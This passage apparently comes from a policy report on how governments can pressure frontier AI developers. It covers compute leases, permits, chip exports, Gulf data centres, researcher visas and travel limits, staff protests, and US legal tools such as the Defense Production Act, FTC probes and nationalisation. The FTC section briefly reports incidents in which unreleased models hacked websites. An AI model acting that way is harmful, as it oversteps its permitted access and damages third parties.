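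Renting does not leave a developer free to move, either. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares Anthropic's spending on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the leases it had signed that had not yet started by the end of June. Some of its power and data-centre contracts last 20 years, include payments owed whether or not it uses the capacity, and pass on fuel costs without a limit. If a state government made such a site more expensive to run, Anthropic would be almost as stuck as an owner. Its latest total for computing commitments is $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Press reports have given lower totals, partly because the categories in the prospectus overlap.

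Similarly, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). At full size, the campus would have about five times the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

### Permits, land and electricity

Local, state and federal governments in the United States share control over whether a company can build a data centre. Local governments control zoning, and state agencies issue most air permits and regulate utilities. The federal government has the most power over its own land, interstate electricity markets and certain environmental permits.

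Washington has mainly used these powers to help developers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts and to make federal land available for them. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. This help gives officials leverage because they can offer it to one firm and not to another. A developer that is never offered land falls behind its competitors, but it may have no decision to challenge in court.

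Local consent is becoming harder to get. A Gallup poll in March 2026 found that 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area. By the summer, 54% thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January, according to a Pew survey cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, warns that grid capacity and permitting rules are tightening and political opposition is growing. Anthropic has publicly promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause, including the cost of new grid equipment. Such promises are now among the concessions developers make to get permission to build.

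Cutting electricity can also be the quickest way to stop a running site. Texas passed a law in June 2025 that lets its grid operator make large new users cut their demand during an emergency. Using such a power to punish a company in a political dispute would risk a lawsuit, so officials who wanted to apply pressure would more likely delay the company's next grid connection. Some of Anthropic's planned sites will generate their own power from natural gas, which will make them less dependent on the grid, but they will still need pipelines, fuel and air permits.

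### Deciding who gets chips

The US government's decisions on exports affect how many chips are left for American buyers, though officials do not normally tell Nvidia which domestic developer to supply. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. In January the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing sales case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. These exports would reduce the supply to American buyers only if the factories that make the chips had no spare capacity.

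Some members of Congress wanted a law giving American buyers priority for chips. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included such a rule, but Nvidia lobbied against it and Congress left it out of the final text in December 2025. The rule would have benefited American developers by restricting Nvidia. Companies along the supply chain therefore have different interests, and a government can win over some of them by constraining others.

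### Deciding who gets a firm's capacity

A shortage of chips also gives a developer leverage, because it has less to lose if any one customer leaves, including a ministry. Anthropic's prospectus says customer demand has consistently exceeded the computing power available. Suppose a firm can serve 100 units of demand and customers want 120, of which the government wants 10. If the government leaves, the firm can sell those 10 units to customers it had been turning away. If total demand were only 90, those 10 units would go unsold.

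Firms also decide which countries to serve. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. The same month, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon. Withholding capacity puts little pressure on a government that can buy the same service from a competitor, so it is most effective when one firm's model is clearly better than the rest.

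### Data centres in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have spare energy and capital, and both want American chips. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares four of their agreements with American companies. The UAE government effectively controls G42, the country's leading AI company, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain.

| Agreement | Who owns the site | Who runs the computers | US oversight as of October 2025 |
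|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 (2024) | G42 | Microsoft | Binding security agreement and a conditional chip licence |
| Stargate UAE (2025) | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and others (expected) | Partnership between the two governments, details unsettled |
| Amazon and Humain (2025) | Not disclosed | Amazon | Ordinary export controls |
| Nvidia and Humain (2025) | Humain | Humain | Ordinary export controls |

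Data centres in the UAE appeal to American developers because they add capacity while grid connections at home are scarce. The first phase of Stargate UAE would have about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each does the work of about 2.5 H100s, that is roughly a seventh of the computing capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The whole campus could eventually reach 5 gigawatts. But it would give developers little protection from US government pressure, because an American company would be running American chips under a US export licence.

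The Gulf states gain leverage from owning the land, buildings and power supply. Microsoft seems to have guarded against this leverage, since its agreement with G42 provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts. The UAE also gains influence by investing. It has promised to help pay for data centres of equal power in the United States, and its AI fund, MGX, has invested in both OpenAI and xAI. Regional conflict could weaken this influence. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that the war in Iran could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt the flow of Gulf money into AI.

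However, the export terms give the US government more control than the developers or their hosts have. A preliminary agreement would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 400,000 going to American companies and 100,000 to G42. Chavez expects the licences to bar Chinese technology and personnel and to give US officials inspection rights. G42 had already removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. These decisions were formally voluntary, but G42 was seeking American technology at the time. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the first large sales directly to G42 and Humain, of up to 35,000 GB300 chips or their equivalent each.

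Licence conditions depend on enforcement, and smugglers have evaded them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Inspectors can watch a huge campus in Abu Dhabi more easily than a series of small shipments, but they may not know who is using its computers remotely. American control is weakest in Nvidia's agreement with Humain, a Saudi state company that will own and operate everything.

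China cannot yet offer a real alternative to American chips, which limits how hard the Gulf states can bargain. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. As long as Gulf data centres need new American chips every few years, the US government can ask for new conditions each time.

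## Who controls skilled staff and the knowledge they carry

A government that took over a developer's chips, buildings and model weights would still need people who could build the next model. It could not confiscate their knowledge or use a court order to make them work well. Firms also struggle to keep these people. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not let employers enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. Firms there have to rely mainly on pay, shares that staff receive only if they stay, and staff's belief in the work. Going public makes it easier for staff to leave, because they can eventually sell the shares they have earned.

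### Codified, tacit and organisational knowledge

*The Battle over Knowledge* (Alfaro, Chen and Javorcik, 2026) divides what companies know into three kinds. Codified knowledge is written down or built into a product, like code or model weights. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as a sense of why a training run is going wrong. Organisational knowledge consists of a firm's routines, coordination and supplier relationships, which let a team do things its members could not do separately.

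| Kind of knowledge | How it moves | Who can restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Codified | Someone copies a file or ships a product | The firm, through security and trade-secret law; the state, through export controls |
| Tacit | A person changes jobs or works alongside others | The state, through visas, clearances and travel rules; the firm, mainly through pay |
| Organisational | A buyer acquires the firm or hires most of a team | Regulators who review mergers and foreign investment |

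Codified knowledge is the easiest to track, but a determined rival can often find a substitute for it. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of civilian products with military uses. The affected Chinese firms then raised their research spending by 49% and their patenting by 41%, according to a study that Alfaro and colleagues cite. Personal contact seems harder to replace. According to another study they cite, when the United States put Chinese firms on its export blacklist, patenting fell only at firms that had collaborated with Americans.

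The law protects a firm's files much better than the skills its staff take with them when they leave. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computers for the benefit of firms in China. He had uploaded thousands of pages to a personal account. If he had taken only the general skills he gained at Google, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case.

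Organisational knowledge usually changes hands through an acquisition or partnership, as Alfaro and colleagues note, but AI companies have also obtained it by hiring another firm's staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive of the start-up Inflection AI and most of its roughly 70 employees, and paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Britain's competition regulator decided that it could review the arrangement as a merger, then cleared it. Inflection's staff moved willingly, whereas a government that took over a developer by force would get its organisational knowledge only if enough employees agreed to stay.

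### Where leading researchers come from and work

The best public data come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) use samples of NeurIPS authors from 2019 and 2022 and treat the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin.

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
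| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |

In 2019, only 31% of the researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in the United States. Another 27% had studied in China, 11% in Europe and 11% in India. US institutions have since come to depend more heavily on people of American or Chinese origin, who made up 75% of their leading researchers in the later sample, up from 58%, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*.

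Sheehan and Zhuang then looked up the 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were working at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The ten who went to China had disproportionate influence. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

The 87 had already settled in the United States, so their choice is weak evidence of whether the next generation will come. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more Chinese researchers now stay in China from the start. Some who recently moved back told The Economist that jobs, interesting work and family outweighed the long hours at Chinese firms. Political hostility may also matter. One study that Alfaro and colleagues cite found that rising tensions made ethnically Chinese students 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and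 that ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8–11% less productive.

These figures describe people who publish at a conference. Frontier developers publish much less than they used to, and they do not routinely disclose their employees' nationalities. In June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg named the first eleven researchers he had hired for Meta's superintelligence laboratory. All were immigrants and seven had been born in China, according to the New York Times. But many foreign-born researchers are now American citizens or permanent residents, so the government has less power over them than their origins suggest.

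### Visas and their price

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee applied only to people seeking entry from outside the country, according to the National Law Review. It did not affect staff renewing an H-1B or moving to a new employer. Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision* adds that foreigners already in the United States could generally switch to an H-1B without triggering the fee. The fee therefore did not apply to many researchers who arrive as students and stay.

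A frontier developer can afford the H-1B visa fee. Spread over the visa's initial term of up to three years, the fee adds about 3% to the cost of a researcher who earns $1 million a year, but 22% to the cost of a start-up engineer who earns $150,000. The fee could even help the largest developers by making it harder for small ones to recruit abroad.

The power to grant exemptions gives officials more leverage than the $100,000 fee per hire does. Trump's proclamation let the secretary of homeland security exempt a person, a company or a whole industry in the national interest. An administration could therefore exempt a firm it liked and make a competitor pay, although the fee would hurt a large developer much less than being denied visas altogether.

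Conflicting court rulings have made the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas hard to plan around. A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). An appeals court refused in July to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). A court in Washington, D.C., had earlier upheld the fee. Trump extended his order in September while the litigation continued (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, 2026).

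### Export rules and security clearances

US export rules also apply inside American offices. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, the Commerce Department generally counts this as an export to the employee's country, and the company may need a licence before that person can do the job. This "deemed export" rule exempts permanent residents and published research. The government can use export powers to keep part of a firm's workforce from using its technology, as it did with the June 2026 order that barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two of the company's models.

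The US government also restricts what Americans may do for foreigners. Since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to support advanced chip production at Chinese facilities. Alfaro and colleagues argue that such a rule misses some of the activity it is meant to stop, because border officials cannot inspect what a person knows. It also scares people away from legitimate research. Companies have reason to keep their American staff away from work involving China, which breaks up the internal networks that made the companies productive.

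The government decides who can do classified work. It normally gives security clearances only to US citizens, and courts rarely second-guess its decisions. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company that employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Fewer than ten SentinelOne employees held clearances, yet Krebs resigned within days. A similar order would do more harm to an AI developer that does a lot of classified work.

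Security clearances would also create a problem for a government that wanted to run a frontier developer as a secret state project. It would have to exclude many of the foreign researchers, make exceptions for them, or wait for them to become citizens. Excluding them might protect secrets from foreign governments, but those governments could then try to recruit experienced people who had just lost their jobs.

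### China's travel limits

The US government mostly controls who may enter the country, while China has begun to control which AI researchers may leave. Some private-sector engineers in China already had to report their foreign trips, and in 2025 officials reportedly advised leading researchers to avoid the United States. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a Bloomberg report from May, states that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need official approval before they travel abroad. Officials choose them by their importance to the country, so a junior researcher with rare skills could need approval when a senior manager does not.

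By September the authorities had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, notes that this is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether it covers every restricted person's family. Restricting families matters because a researcher who travels alone has more reason to come back. New border rules that took effect on 15 September also allow officials to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

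These limits give the Chinese government some control over tacit knowledge that it could not get by guarding files. They also weaken any threat by a Chinese developer to move abroad, since its founders might have to stay behind. But ThePrint points out that the limits may encourage ambitious engineers to leave before anyone in government considers them important. Officials also can't force the researchers they keep in Beijing to found a company or take a risky idea seriously.

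### Employees as a third party

Staff can use the threat of leaving against their own managers as well as against a government. In the most successful case, OpenAI's staff used it against the company's board. The board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The board had full legal authority over OpenAI but risked losing almost all the staff, and Altman returned within five days. The employees had a credible alternative employer and could move as a group, taking much of the organisational knowledge with them. Many also expected to make money from a pending share sale that Altman's removal had put in doubt.

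Staff who objected to government work have had mixed results. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. The contract was small for Google, so it lost little revenue by giving it up. The Pentagon continued the work with other suppliers, including Palantir, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

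Google was less accommodating in April 2024, when employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. In August 2025, Microsoft also dismissed employees who protested about its work for Israel. When it cut off the Israeli intelligence unit a month later, it credited The Guardian's reporting.

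Managers have to guess how many of the people who sign a petition would really resign. Suppose a military contract would earn a firm $200 million and each lost researcher would cost $5 million to replace. The firm should refuse the contract if 100 researchers would leave, because replacing them would cost $500 million, but accept it if only 20 would leave, because replacing them would cost $100 million. A firm that wants to refuse anyway benefits from its staff's objections, because it can truthfully tell officials that agreeing would damage it. This helps less if the government can turn to a competitor whose staff do not object.

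During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, employees at rival firms tried to prevent the government from turning to another supplier. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to hold to Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's ban on Anthropic. Days later it revised the wording to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, but customers had protested too, so it is unclear how much the employees influenced the change. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, still resigned, and the agreement stayed in place. In April hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work, and Google reportedly signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon the same week.

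The 2026 protests seem to have changed some contract terms without stopping the government from getting the technology. Employees may have more influence over what officials know. California's SB 53 protects staff at large developers who report catastrophic risks. Their reports give the state information that managers might prefer to withhold, which strengthens the government's position against the firm.

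### What happens when AI does the research

OpenAI aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI did most of a developer's research, resignations might do less damage, and a government would have less reason to fear that a takeover would leave it without the staff to continue the work.

Whether this is right depends on whether AI replaces researchers or still needs them. Suppose half of the researchers resign after a takeover.

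| Share of research done by people | Output lost if AI can work without them | Output lost if every project needs a person to direct it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 50% |

In the last column, automation makes the firm more productive but leaves it just as exposed to resignations, because people still have to choose the experiments and check the results. The real situation is probably somewhere between the middle and last columns, and it will move toward the middle one as AI systems get better at making those choices. Until then, a few people could become harder to replace while most of their colleagues become easier to replace. A government might find 20 people easier to win over than 2,000, but each of the 20 could do more harm by refusing.

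Automation would also codify some tacit knowledge. An AI system that has learned to diagnose a failed training run stores that skill in its weights, and its records show which experiments it tried and why. Anyone who seized the weights and records would gain some of the knowledge that used to leave with staff, though how long it stayed valuable would depend on how fast rivals advanced. They would still need computers to run the system and people who could judge its work, especially if its developer had trained it to refuse certain military tasks.

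A developer that automates its research depends less on its staff, but it also loses some of its protection against the state, since it can no longer warn officials that its best people would quit. Employees face something like Vernon's obsolescing bargain, because their bargaining power is greatest while the firm still needs to learn what they know. Those who want binding limits on how the firm's models are used therefore have reason to demand them before the firm succeeds in automating its research.

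## The legal powers a government holds over a domestic AI firm

A government may be able to give a firm an order even if it cannot win over the firm's staff. US officials can draw on laws about wartime production, deceptive business practices, monopolies and exports, and Congress could authorize them to take over a company. Congress wrote most of these laws long before frontier AI existed, so officials and firms often have to guess how a judge would apply them.

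### The main US powers compared

| Power | What triggers it | Who decides | How fast it acts | What a court can review | What it costs the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order under the Defense Production Act | A defence need | The president, usually through an agency | Days or weeks | Whether the order fits the act | Little beyond the normal price |
| Compelled contract or allocation under the same act | A defence need, plus scarcity if the order controls civilian supply | The president, usually through an agency | Weeks, or longer if the firm sues | Whether the act covers the demand, and free-speech claims | A lawsuit and an unwilling supplier |
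| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Suspected unfair or deceptive conduct | The commission | Weeks to get documents, years to impose a remedy | The scope of the demand, then the merits | Staff time |
| Antitrust action | A merger that may harm competition, or abuse of a monopoly | The Justice Department or the commission, then a judge | A month or more to delay a merger, years to break up a firm | The whole case | Long litigation, and perhaps a weaker national champion |
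| Supply-chain risk designation | A finding that a supplier endangers national security | The secretary of war | Days or weeks | Procedure, motive and legal basis | The loss of a supplier |
| Is-informed letter, which tells one firm that it needs an export licence | A security risk from specified exports | The Commerce Department | The same day | Very little | Lost exports and foreign trust |
| Seizure of the firm | A law that authorises it | Congress and the president | Usually months | Legal authority and compensation | The firm's full value, and perhaps its staff |

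### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 so that President Truman could direct industry during the Korean War. Later presidents have used it for purposes ranging from making missiles to speeding up deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Congress let four of the act's seven original titles, or parts, expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Those four had allowed the president to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer and property loans.

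The power to compel companies comes from Title I of the Defense Production Act, which is still in force. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two parts of it. The first is the priority order, which requires a company to fill the government's order before its other work. If an AI developer doesn't have enough computing power to meet demand, its other customers have to wait. The military uses these orders routinely, including for software, and pays for what it receives. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a frontier AI firm, but its executives would take the risk of prison seriously.

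Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary for defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but has hardly used the allocation power since, so courts have said little about its limits. To control how companies distribute a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military cannot get enough without seriously disrupting that market. Such a finding would be hard to defend if rival developers were offering similar models on the government's terms. The government therefore has its strongest legal case against a firm it cannot replace, but antagonising that firm would also do the government the most harm.

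Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government fund companies through loans, purchases and subsidies. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for the act for the 2027 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have used the act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence. That wider definition could benefit AI firms. In April 2026, for example, Trump invoked Title III to expand the supply of natural gas, which many planned data centres need.

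Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from firms. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a later president could issue another. Such reports make it harder for a firm to exaggerate its costs or the limits of its models.

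The same title of the Defense Production Act lets competitors make voluntary agreements that antitrust and contract law might otherwise forbid, according to The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*. The president must first find a possible threat to national defence. Trump made such a finding about munitions supply in a June 2026 memorandum, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The government could offer AI developers similar protection if they wanted to coordinate on security.

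### Whether the act can change a model or its terms

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth, the secretary of war, threatened to use the act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth wanted a clause allowing any lawful use.

Rozenshtein argues that the legality of such an order depends on what the government demands. The government could clearly demand priority access to the service Anthropic already sells. Whether it could demand access without the usage limits is less clear. The government could argue that this would change only the contract, not the model or its weights. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject an order for something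 it does not supply, or from a buyer who refuses its regular terms, but the department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favors the government in this dispute.

The government would have a weaker legal case if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe they can make companies supply things they do not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had intended to grant that power. The government could respond that the act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. But the Supreme Court has become more skeptical of claims that vague laws grant sweeping powers, and it rejected Trump's emergency tariffs partly for that reason.

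The closest precedent for ordering Anthropic to retrain a model is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, ruling that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic because the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, while the FBI relied on a general law about court orders. A retraining order would also raise a free-speech question that the Apple dispute did not settle. If choosing how a model answers is an editorial decision, the government would be making Anthropic express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognised in 2024 that some algorithmic curation is protected speech, but several justices doubted how far that principle goes.

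Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, describe Hegseth's threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety architecture. If a judge agreed, even a demand to change the terms of use might count as a demand for a new product. In practice, the first demand could also lead to the second. The former AI engineer jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, imagines Anthropic supplying a model without contractual limits, which then refuses certain military tasks because of its training. Officials would then have to demand retraining, for which they have less legal support.

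Hegseth would not have needed to win in court if the threat alone had changed Anthropic's behaviour, but Amodei refused on the company's behalf on the Thursday, as Froman recounts in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*. By Friday the administration had apparently dropped that threat and turned to the supply-chain designation, according to Lawfare. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as essential to defence and the other as a danger to it.

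Carrying out the threat would also have hurt the administration politically, because it needed Congress to renew the act that year. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports a warning from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim that using the act against American companies would destroy the bipartisan support that sustained it.

### The act's status in late 2026

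Congress has since extended the act only briefly, with a funding law that moved its expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The House passed that law by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September, and Trump signed it the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. At the start of December, the powers to compel companies were therefore days from lapsing unless Congress renewed them again. A few provisions are permanent, including those on voluntary agreements and foreign investment review (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

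A firm could try to delay a disputed order until the act expired, but this would be unlikely to work, because Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend it to 2031 and restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The restriction would only weakly limit the president, who decides when to declare a national emergency.

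### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has authority over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can investigate a company's safety claims without showing any defence need. It opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and later confirmed that it had subpoenaed both (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026).

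On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, the same day the company was pitching its share sale to investors (Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The timing may have been a coincidence, since the investigation was already months old and followed incidents in which developers' unreleased models had hacked websites. But a company selling shares has to tell buyers about serious legal risks, so even an unproven allegation can affect the share price.

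Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs the White House task force that deals with AI companies over such incidents. A firm that bargains with the task force therefore faces an official who can also investigate the firm. Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, which left fewer people inside the agency to object if it used an investigation to gain concessions on another matter.

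The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It usually seeks a settlement that lets it supervise the company for 20 years. Breaking the settlement can be expensive, as it was for Facebook, which paid $5 billion in 2019. The agency has also made several companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. A frontier developer would fear that remedy more than a fine. But the FTC has used it only against far smaller systems, and a large developer would fight it in court.

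### Antitrust

Antitrust law gives officials leverage quickly when a firm wants to merge, but slowly in almost all other cases. Companies must notify the government of large acquisitions and usually wait 30 days before completing them. Regulators can extend the wait by months by requesting more documents, which may be enough to end a deal whose financing is about to expire.

A monopoly case can take years, and a case against a large investor can put pressure on an AI developer that isn't accused of anything. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. The department asked the judge to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the request in March 2025 after Anthropic objected. The judge decided on remedies in September 2025 and declined to make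 Google sell its Chrome browser.

A monopoly case against OpenAI or Anthropic would be difficult, because they compete closely with each other and with Google. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are more exposed, since each has a dominant older business that regulators can challenge.

### The steel seizure and the duty to pay

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most US steel mills hours before a strike was due to begin. He argued that a stoppage would endanger troops. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the authority to seize the mills.

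Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion provides the usual test of presidential power. A president's legal position is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when the action goes against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing. The Defense Production Act still contained a power to requisition property in 1952, but Truman's administration considered the procedure too slow for the crisis. That power expired in 1953, so a president who seized an AI firm today would have even less support from the act.

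The Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows the president to take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it with factories and mines in mind, and it covers "articles or materials". It is unclear whether a court would apply it to an AI model or laboratory.

If a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, even if the takeover is temporary. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government compensate a coal company for losses while the government controlled its mine during wartime. The court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so a developer could probably claim payment for its weights and code as well as its buildings. A takeover of a company worth $1 trillion could therefore cost about as much as the US spends on its military in a year.

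Regulating an AI company costs the state far less than buying it, because courts seldom require compensation for a rule that merely makes a business less valuable. A licensing law that cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 20% would cost its owners $200 billion and might cost the Treasury nothing. Officials therefore have a strong reason to control what a company does without buying it.

### Would nationalising a laboratory be lawful and practical?

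Congress could probably authorise a takeover. Courts interpret "public use" broadly, and the federal government has nationalised a whole industry before. It took over the railways in December 1917 under a law passed the previous year, paid their owners rent based on past earnings, and returned them in 1920. An order from the president alone would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, because opponents could cite the steel case and the requisition power that Congress let lapse. Even Congress normally could not order a laboratory's researchers to stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour.

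Froman, who heads the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, sets out both sides of the political argument. A state may not be fully sovereign if a private firm can restrict its use of a decisive military technology, but citizens may lose control if the state can use that technology without restraint. The case for public ownership would become more persuasive if a model could cause mass casualties in the wrong hands, or if the armed forces depended on one company to supply it. But the government could pursue many of the same aims through security rules, inspections and long-term contracts.

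The practical objection to using these powers is that the government might capture a laboratory and lose what made it valuable. In jhallard's scenario, the government gains access to an existing model, but rivals overtake it within months. The government then forces the company to retrain a newer model. A few important researchers leave, the remaining teams slow down, and investors lose confidence. The government has to bail out the company, and the bailout brings more reporting and secrecy, which slow the work further. Customers leave, and the government is left controlling a laboratory that is no longer at the frontier.

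jhallard invented this sequence of events and assumes that researchers would have somewhere else to go. If the government took over every leading American laboratory at once, they would have fewer alternatives at home. Many might also cooperate willingly in a war, as physicists did in the Manhattan Project. The government kept that project's main laboratory, Los Alamos, after the war but let the University of California run it, so state ownership does not require civil servants to manage the research.

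In the US, full nationalisation seems less likely than a gradual increase in control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a progression from reporting requirements to conditions on release, and then to classified work and government priority over computing power. The companies would stay privately owned but come to resemble weapons manufacturers. The government could also take a stake in them, as it did in Intel. A sudden breakthrough by a rival or a serious attack could still make full nationalisation more likely, since governments accept drawbacks in a crisis that they would otherwise refuse.

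### China

China's government has wider legal powers over its AI firms and less need to use them formally. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. The Communist Party has branches inside many private companies. State bodies have also bought 1% stakes that come with a board seat in some technology businesses, including a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021.

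Informal instructions can be even quicker than formal orders. Officials can summon managers for a talk, or tell companies which chips to buy, without publishing an order that a court could review. A company that refuses may risk its next licence, its access to state computing centres and its executives' freedom to travel. Outsiders often learn of an instruction only from press reports, so it is hard to judge how often companies resist.

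The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little reason to seize its leading laboratories because it has this wide choice of tools. The laboratories need skilled engineers, open research networks and freedom to experiment, and a takeover could damage all three. Even informal steering can delay their work. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips and the training runs failed.

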